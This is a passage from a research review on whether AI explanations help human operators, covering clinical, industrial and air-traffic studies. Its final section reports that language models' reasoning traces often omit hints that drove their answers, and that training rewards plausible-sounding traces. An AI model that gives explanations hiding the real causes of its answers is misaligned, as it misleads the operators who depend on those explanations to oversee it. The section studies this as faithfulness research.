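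Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments that shows both outcomes with the same interface and equally accurate AIs. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The experiments they reviewed appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have since become much better, so they are now likely to outperform people on more tasks.

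They also found that results were no better in experiments with explanations than in experiments without them. This is weaker evidence than that from the other two meta-analyses, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Their comparison with the better partner also matters less where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. A hospital that will not let an alarm direct its nurses mainly needs to know whether the nurses do better with the alarm than without it.

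### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld account for these results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not help with this.

In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can verify the answer only by solving the maze, which makes the advice pointless. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it with a finger and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the routes that work and solve the other mazes themselves. This way, the person and the AI together can be more accurate than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

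In many computer science problems, finding a solution takes far longer than checking one. However, checking a proposed solution does not always show whether one exists. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but if the proposed route crosses a wall, another route may still work.

Predictions about people rarely come with explanations that let someone check them. When a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a list of the factors behind the prediction describes how the model reached it, but gives a judge no way to check whether the prediction is true. Similarly, a nurse can use the chart to confirm that a patient's lactate is high, but not that the patient is getting worse.

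Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people and AI together did not achieve complementary performance. In three, they achieved it even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. In the other five, which included mazes and trivia questions, explanations led to complementary performance. These were the only tasks in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. However, they classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. Classifying the explanations before running the experiment would make a stronger test.

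Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. That is right for the maze, where a valid route is useful however the AI found it. It is less convincing when nobody can check the answer, because the operator's only protection may then be noticing that the model used a bad reason. Fok and Weld acknowledge this as the best case for explaining a model's reasoning. A nurse who learns that an alarm depended on the ward has not verified anything about the patient, but she has a good reason to look more carefully, provided the explanation is faithful.

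Even when people can check an AI's answer, they may decide that it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat this as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a correct answer earns £1 and the AI is wrong one time in five. Checking every answer then gains at most 20p per question on average. If a person would want 30p for the effort of checking, skipping it is reasonable. If an explanation reduces that amount to 10p, checking becomes worthwhile.

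Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people were less likely to over-rely on the AI when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer paid more. The last study used a method from psychology that puts a price on mental effort, and its results also supported the idea. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make checking the AI's answers easy enough.

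A maze suits this theory unusually well because a drawn route shows whether the answer is right. The theory still suggests why a nurse on a busy ward might stop reading explanations. Missing a sick patient is very harmful, but if alarms are frequent and usually right, each check is unlikely to change what the nurse does.

Explanations may also save time without improving decisions. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a game and a simulated radiology task, explanations did not reduce people's excessive reliance on automated advice and sometimes increased it, although people finished faster with them.

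### Miller's alternative to recommendations

Miller, one of the researchers on that study, had come to doubt by 2023 that an AI should recommend an answer and then explain it. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you the answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

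Most decision aids recommend an option. Miller argues that people then fix on the recommendation and find it hard to judge how far to trust it, and that they lose control over which options they examine. His remedy, evaluative AI, leaves out the recommendation. The system may narrow the options to a manageable number, and then shows evidence for and against any option the person wants to consider. For a skin lesion, it might rule out the unlikely conditions and let the doctor compare the evidence for three plausible ones.

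Miller's proposal also revises his earlier advice to give contrastive explanations. He now groups these with Bluster's approach, because they give only the evidence that favours the recommendation. A doctor who asks why the system did not diagnose melanoma learns what counts against melanoma but not what counts for it.

Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to shortlist possibilities, then look for evidence about each, and the good ones also look for evidence against their favourite. He intends it for decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely, that leave time to think, and for which a person is accountable. Responding to an alarm that calls a nurse to a bedside fails at least two of those conditions, but a doctor's diagnosis of the patient afterwards may meet them all.

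The show of hands is weak evidence, since people who say they want to think harder may not do so. Miller himself reports that participants disliked cognitive forcing more than any other design they tried, although it reduced over-reliance somewhat.

### Putting a number on the evidence

A system that shows evidence on both sides needs a way to measure it. One option is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation e is if a hypothesis h is true with how likely it is if h is false:

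weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the observation makes no difference. With base-2 logarithms, each point doubles or halves the odds, depending on its sign.

Take the hypothesis that the nurse's patient is deteriorating, with invented frequencies for two observations.

| Observation | Among deteriorating patients | Among other patients | Ratio | Weight |
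|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2 |
| Normal blood pressure | 40% | 80% | 1/2 | −1 |
| Both together | | | 2 | +1 |

High lactate supports deterioration, normal blood pressure counts against it, and the total weight of +1 doubles the odds. If one patient in five is deteriorating to begin with, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one in three. The patient is probably not deteriorating, even though the evidence favours deterioration. A screen that showed only the weights could mislead a nurse, so it should also show how common deterioration is.

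Adding the weights assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether the patient is deteriorating. If patients with high lactate were also less likely to have normal blood pressure, the total would be wrong.

With only two hypotheses, looking at the weights for the other one adds no information, because the weights for "not deteriorating" are the same numbers with opposite signs, −2 and +1. With three or more, each hypothesis has its own weights, and a person can see when two hypotheses are almost equally well supported.

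### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach on 302 people recruited online. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and estimated how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer. For the two groups that did not see the answer, "advice" in the table means the AI's hidden prediction.

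| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (agreed with wrong advice) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance (disagreed with right advice) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so confident mistakes raise it most. Someone who gives 90% to a wrong answer scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36.

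People who saw evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups and took no longer. Compared with people who saw the AI's answer, they agreed with its mistakes far less often but rejected its correct answers more often (24.4% vs. 17.8%).

That exchange is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. Over 100 such decisions, the evidence would stop people from following about 10 wrong answers and about 3 right ones. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people behaved in the same way, the evidence would stop them from following about 4 wrong answers and about 5 right ones. The exchange breaks even when the AI is right about 76% of the time. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people choose among three prices, so a person who avoids the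 AI's mistake can still choose another wrong answer.

In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when it supported two prices almost equally. But for one expensive house the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium. Withholding a mistaken model's recommendation doesn't protect people from its error if the evidence they see comes from the same model.

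Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, ran an independent test with 375 people in Germany. Each read 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Participants could earn up to £6 for accuracy on top of a £3 fee. In the group that followed Miller's proposal, people pressed one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it.

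| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that had to ask for evidence had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With only four estimates per person, the scores were noisy, so the experiment shows no benefit from the proposal but does not prove harm. All three groups that could see evidence took significantly longer than the group without AI.

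Of the 91 people who had the buttons, 57 (63%) looked at the evidence on both sides every time. People in every group with AI support also mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when describing how they had decided. Among those without AI, 92% named at least one, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI even when it made no recommendation.

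Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. The income task had only two outcomes, so the evidence against one was the evidence for the other. Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to the break-even point calculated above, so hiding its recommendation had less potential benefit. Both experiments tested lay people on short tasks, whereas Miller had accountable experts in mind.

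### A clinic that compared its judgement with the AI's

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, observed experts of that kind. Over 18 months they followed a team in Norway developing an AI to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians tried it on nine infants. The clinicians saw each estimate only after deciding on the infant's care, so that the experiment would not affect treatment.

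The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked, but existing explanation methods had not satisfied them. When asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed, so the team showed them only the model's estimate and waited for questions. For the second infant, the AI estimated a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen.

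The developers found their answer by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician replayed ten seconds of video three times, pointing at the screen, until her two colleagues saw what she saw. The developers then added a graph of the AI's risk estimate for every five seconds of video, so the clinicians could replay the highest-risk parts. For the third infant, the overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians watched that part again and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

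The hardest case was the eighth infant. The AI estimated a risk of 76%, far above its threshold of 35%, while the clinicians had judged the risk low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, in which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

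Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as an example of evaluative AI, because the clinicians used it to test the AI's judgement against their own. But the graph fits only part of Miller's proposal, because the system still gave its own verdict and the graph did not set out evidence for and against each possibility. It fits Fok and Weld's account at least as well, since it made checking quicker by letting clinicians review a few seconds of video instead of three minutes. The graph could not show why the model rated those seconds as risky. A clinician who replays only the peaks may also miss a sign that the model failed to detect.

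The study shows how the explanation became part of the clinicians' work and that they were willing to use it, but not that it improved their decisions. Nobody compared their decisions with those of clinicians who had no graph, and doctors can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old. The study also does not report whether the AI or the clinicians were right about the eighth infant.

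## What happened when working operators used explanations

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. Unlike the Norwegian study, both included a comparison group that saw no explanations.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one lesion, again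 with or without heatmaps.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of good items that they pass. Both shares count equally, so the few faulty items affect the score as much as the many good ones.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
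| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Both groups improved with heatmaps, but in different ways. The factory workers became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 80 to 96 percentage points, while the radiologists' gap grew only from 30 to 33. Heatmaps mainly led the radiologists to agree with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. They did not find more lesions, but they wrongly reported lesions in about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays, down from about 14.

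The figures for overruled errors come from very few images. The AI's accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes in each experiment, missing two faults and raising three false alarms. The average factory worker therefore overruled 4.8 of the five mistakes with heatmaps and 4.3 without. The average radiologist overruled 2.5 with heatmaps and 2.9 without, but Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. Five mistakes are too few to show which kinds of error a heatmap helps people catch.

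Neither experiment had a group working without AI. In the factory task, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps did better. Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Faults appeared in 14% of images, which is more often than in normal work and may have kept people more alert than usual.

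### A model that clinicians should have rejected

An operator most needs an explanation when the model is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this case on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps as explanations.

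The researchers trained one of the biased models to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia detector, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model therefore gave high scores to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked areas outside the lungs, such as bones, whose density reveals age.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
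|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change in accuracy with the biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models made them considerably less accurate, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7-point recovery would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

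The Hospitalist reports that most of the harm from the biased models came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions patients did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and answered an online survey. They were clinicians who treat such patients, and specialists who read X-rays all day might have seen more significance in a heatmap over the collarbones.

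This result is a problem for proposals to use explanations as a safeguard. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was irrelevant, conclude that the score was worthless, and ignore it when making the diagnosis. A heatmap helps only with the first step. An on-screen message that the model had relied on areas outside the lungs and that its score should carry no weight could have helped with the other two, but nobody tested one here.

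### Ten clinicians, different responses

An average can also hide large differences between operators. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced from ultrasound images of the fetus's head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do.

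The participants assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked without the AI in the first round, saw its estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation paired regions of the image with similar regions of training images.

Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last. The AI's own estimates were off by an average of 9.4 days, so the typical participant would have done better by copying them.

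With explanations, six people improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Three of them illustrate how differently people used the same information:

- One had agreed with the AI on 49% of images and now agreed on 98%. This person said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust, and their error fell by 7.1 days.
- Another rarely agreed with the AI in either round, but used the explanations as a guide to where to look. This person's error also fell by 7.1 days.
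- A third had agreed with the AI on 97% of images. The explanations made this person lose interest in its opinion, agreement dropped to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days.

Nicolson and colleagues looked for traits that would predict who would benefit from explanations. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this, though ten people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The only useful sign was what people said afterwards, since those who called the explanations helpful had generally improved. A hospital could therefore ask staff after a trial period whether the explanations help them, and let those who say no switch them off. It should still check staff results, because the person whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, had described the explanations as interesting.

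The explanations raised people's confidence slightly but not their trust in the model. The main danger in this task was relying on the AI too little. In the last round, participants ignored the AI when it was closer to the truth more than twice as often as they followed it when it was further away.

### Prescribing in intensive care

Many professional decisions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only whether advice changes what people do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with that recommendation and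 a list of the facts that most influenced it.

The AI's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85. For the vasopressor, the two shifts were the same after rounding. The explanation therefore did not increase the advice's influence. This could be good or bad, since the study could not show whether the new doses were better for the patients.

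The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. Some doctors commented that the listed facts did not seem physiologically plausible.

The same researchers then recorded where doctors looked. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses, saw safe or unsafe advice alongside four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses.

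The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations per scenario against 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm this difference.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but from the safe advice by only 0.04. This suggests that many recognised a dangerous dose from the number alone. Their fluid doses showed no such pattern, differing from the unsafe advice by 155 millilitres an hour and from the safe advice by 171.

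Overall, these doctors rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much more favourably than the doctors in the earlier study had. But how useful a doctor found each kind of explanation was unrelated to how long that doctor had looked at it. Neither study supports using ratings to decide which explanation to install. Nicolson and colleagues did find that ratings tracked improvement in accuracy, but these two studies compared ratings with influence and attention. A doctor could find an explanation useful because it gave a good reason to reject the advice.

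### What clinicians like and what helps them

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, studied explanations of a neural network much like the invented hospital alarm. The network estimates whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw feature attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules for five patients. They ranked the facts they considered most important before seeing any explanation, and could revise the ranking after each one.

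All three kinds of explanation changed the rankings and raised participants' reported trust and understanding. Attributions had the strongest effects, and nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together. After using the explanations, physicians considered them more important than nurses did, so a design that suits physicians may not suit the nurses who answer the alarms.

The comparison somewhat favoured attributions, because the researchers added to them any facts from the other two explanations. All five patients were also high-risk, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps a nurse recognise a false alarm. Another 23 people started the survey but did not complete it, and some of them may have been clinicians with little patience for explanations.

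*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Results favoured explanations less often on measures more closely related to patients' safety.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians found the explanations useful in practice | 22 | 91% |
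| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Protection against wrong AI answers | 6 | 33% |

The figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes benefits from the AI's advice. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The heatmap's additional benefit was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it became worse.

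Most of the studies were also small. Of the 51, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 45 emergency physicians saw heatmaps as they read real patients' chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

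Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples, counterfactuals and explanations in medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. This is reasonable, since comparing cases requires more thought than glancing at a coloured region, but the evidence is limited. The strongest study in favour of counterfactuals measured understanding, trust and satisfaction in 118 non-experts. The two studies in which other designs protected clinicians against wrong answers had 10 and 16 participants. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller's evaluative AI would, and the other showed similar past cases.

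### Supervising machines that act

A radiologist judges one image at a time, but a control-room operator has to follow a process that keeps changing while a machine acts on it. Researchers who study these operators therefore also measure situation awareness and mental workload. Situation awareness is how well operators perceive what is happening, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. Mental workload is how much of their attention the task takes up.

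van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on displays that show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Each experiment compared displays that revealed more with displays that revealed less.

| Operator's role | Experiments | Effect of revealing more |
|---|---|---|
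| Responds to the system's proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no added workload |
| Supervises the system and steps in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Only watches | 6 | No clear pattern |

These results are more encouraging than those from medicine, but in 12 of the 17 experiments the participants were students or other people without expertise in the task. More than half of the experiments concerned military tasks such as directing drones. The displays also gave information that many medical explanations lack, such as a vehicle's remaining fuel or planned route, which would help a supervisor even if it explained nothing about the system's reasoning.

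The choice of measure affects the findings too. One experiment found an improvement in situation awareness when it tested what operators knew about the situation, but not when operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure confidence instead.

The best evidence on process control comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, described in the review. In the first two, the displays put information about the automation's activity next to the pump, valve or other component concerned. Operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told them what had failed and why.

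In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and two additional screens showed its past and current activities. The operators' awareness and workload stayed the same, but they noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less. van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. This is a reason to put the invented alarm's explanation beside the patient's readings rather than on a separate screen.

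The review includes one experiment with airline pilots, who worked as ground operators diverting aircraft when a destination was unavailable. A planning system recommended where to land. When it revealed more about its reasons, the pilots checked its plans less, which saves time if the plans are good but could cause them to miss a bad one. Studying real diversions is also difficult because most of these decisions have no inherently right answer, as *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) notes. Its researchers therefore first asked four professional pilots how they would decide in each scenario and why.

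### Air traffic controllers diagnose an agent

In a series of test sessions, air traffic controllers used a display to find out what was wrong with an automated agent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, calculates plans for many aircraft together. For any chosen aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

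Hawk had marked one aircraft as a constraint because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would need five minutes to gain one nautical mile. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, which is a general fault that a developer could correct. They could diagnose it because the display named a specific aircraft whose speed they could check.

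Even with the display, the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have returned to its own route. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but found them "a lot to interpret". Their trust also depended on the quality of the agents' work. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller said they became steadily more negative about it, even though its behaviour was visible.

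Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They do not say how many controllers took part, and they did not measure whether the display improved decisions. The controllers were watching and commenting instead of directing traffic, which left them more time for diagnosis.

### Which explanations were faithful

Studies of operators usually report much more about the operators than about whether the explanations matched the model. The table shows what can be learned from the reported designs and results.

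| Study | Explanation | Evidence about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Heatmaps | For the X-rays, two other methods produced similar heatmaps |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | Heatmaps | They marked signs of age, which the researchers had trained a model to detect |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Similar image regions | The model uses these comparisons to make its estimate, and the four on display accounted for about 80% of its reasoning on average |
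| Nagendran and colleagues, eye-tracking | Four kinds | None is possible, because the AI was fictional |
| Procter and colleagues | Relevant aircraft and plans | The agents identify these aircraft, and Falcon makes these plans, in order to decide |

Agreement between several heatmap methods is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, since the methods could share the same fault. The evidence is better for the heatmaps of the biased models, because the researchers knew what they had trained the models to find, but the clinicians still did not benefit from them. The explanations of the ultrasound model were also largely faithful by design, yet one clinician found that the marked regions were often unrelated to the image being assessed. These two cases are the best evidence from professionals that faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful.

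None of the experiments in the table compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one of the same model, so they cannot show whether faithfulness is necessary or how much of any benefit came from it. The factory heatmaps, for example, might have helped just as much if a separate defect detector had produced them.

### Why the results differ

The factory workers most likely succeeded because they could check what the heatmap pointed to. A worker could look at the marked spot, compare it with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. The controllers could also check a speed. It is harder to tell what a shadow on an X-ray is by looking again, and an intensive-care doctor cannot check a recommended dose until the patient responds. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

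The results also depend on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. The ultrasound model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so an explanation that led someone to agree with it more often would usually reduce that person's error. Agreeing more often with the biased models did harm. The radiologists' improvement therefore might not carry over to a hospital where the AI performs worse than it did in the experiment.

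What the comparison group saw matters just as much, since most of the neurosurgeons' gain over working alone came from the AI's prediction rather than the heatmap. The factory workers' gain of nearly 8 points is more impressive because both groups saw the same score. But the comparison group's results show that the score was hard to use well, so a clearer warning might have produced part of the gain.

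Expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured the effect of the suggestions, but not the effect of adding explanations to them.

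There is less evidence that experts gain more from explanations. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with lay people, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Comparing two pictures of a circuit board apparently does not require much experience. Expertise should matter more when the explanation needs interpreting, as it did for the controllers, who knew from experience that a difference of 12 knots was harmless.

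Time pressure is the hardest factor to assess because none of these experiments varied the time available. The factory workers benefited while spending five seconds on each image, so an explanation can work quickly if it shows people where to look. An explanation that people have to read or reason about needs more time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) therefore reserves a step-by-step replay of another air traffic agent's decisions for training and for reviewing exercises afterwards. The designers judged that the same detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work, but they did not test this.

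## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write its answer and a readable explanation of it in the same text, whereas a heatmap comes from a separate method applied to a model. Suppose the hospital replaced its points table with a language model that reads each patient's notes, decides whether to sound the alarm and explains its decision to the nurse in a paragraph. The paragraph would probably read like a colleague's handover, whether or not it gave the real reason for the alarm.

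Ordinary training does not tie a language model's explanation of its answer to the computation that produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how developers of reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, mostly reward traces that end in the right answer. A trace that reaches the right answer through a false argument earns the same reward as one with a sound argument. Developers also train models on people's preferences between responses, which rewards text that people find convincing.

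*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* gives the example of a model that was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, so that B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the order of the options affected the answer, which neither explanation mentions.

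### Traces, summaries and later explanations

Operators may see three kinds of text, which relate to the answer in different ways.

| Text | When a model writes it | Could it have affected the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | Yes, because the model reads its own trace as it continues |
| Summary of the trace | After the trace | No, and it may omit the step that mattered |
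| Post-hoc explanation | After the answer | No, though it may still describe the causes correctly |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves. Most tests of faithfulness examine the trace, so a good result may not apply to the text users see. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than a model's visible output.

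### Planting a hint

One way to test a trace is to add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions using it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a strict version, in which researchers add a sentence such as "I think the answer is C, but I'm not sure." They keep a case only if the model was wrong without the hint, gave the suggested answer with it, and never mentioned it. In these cases, the trace almost certainly omits something that contributed to the answer.

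The hospital could run the same test on its language model by submitting a patient's notes twice, with and without the remark "the last shift thought she was fine". If the alarm stayed silent only when the remark was present, but the explanation cited only normal blood pressure, it would have left out a cause that the nurse needed to know about.

Reasoning models often fail this test. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. It also describes work on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied after the reasoning trace predicted the use of a hint better than a language model that had read the whole trace. The information was therefore inside the model but missing from the text or hard to find there.

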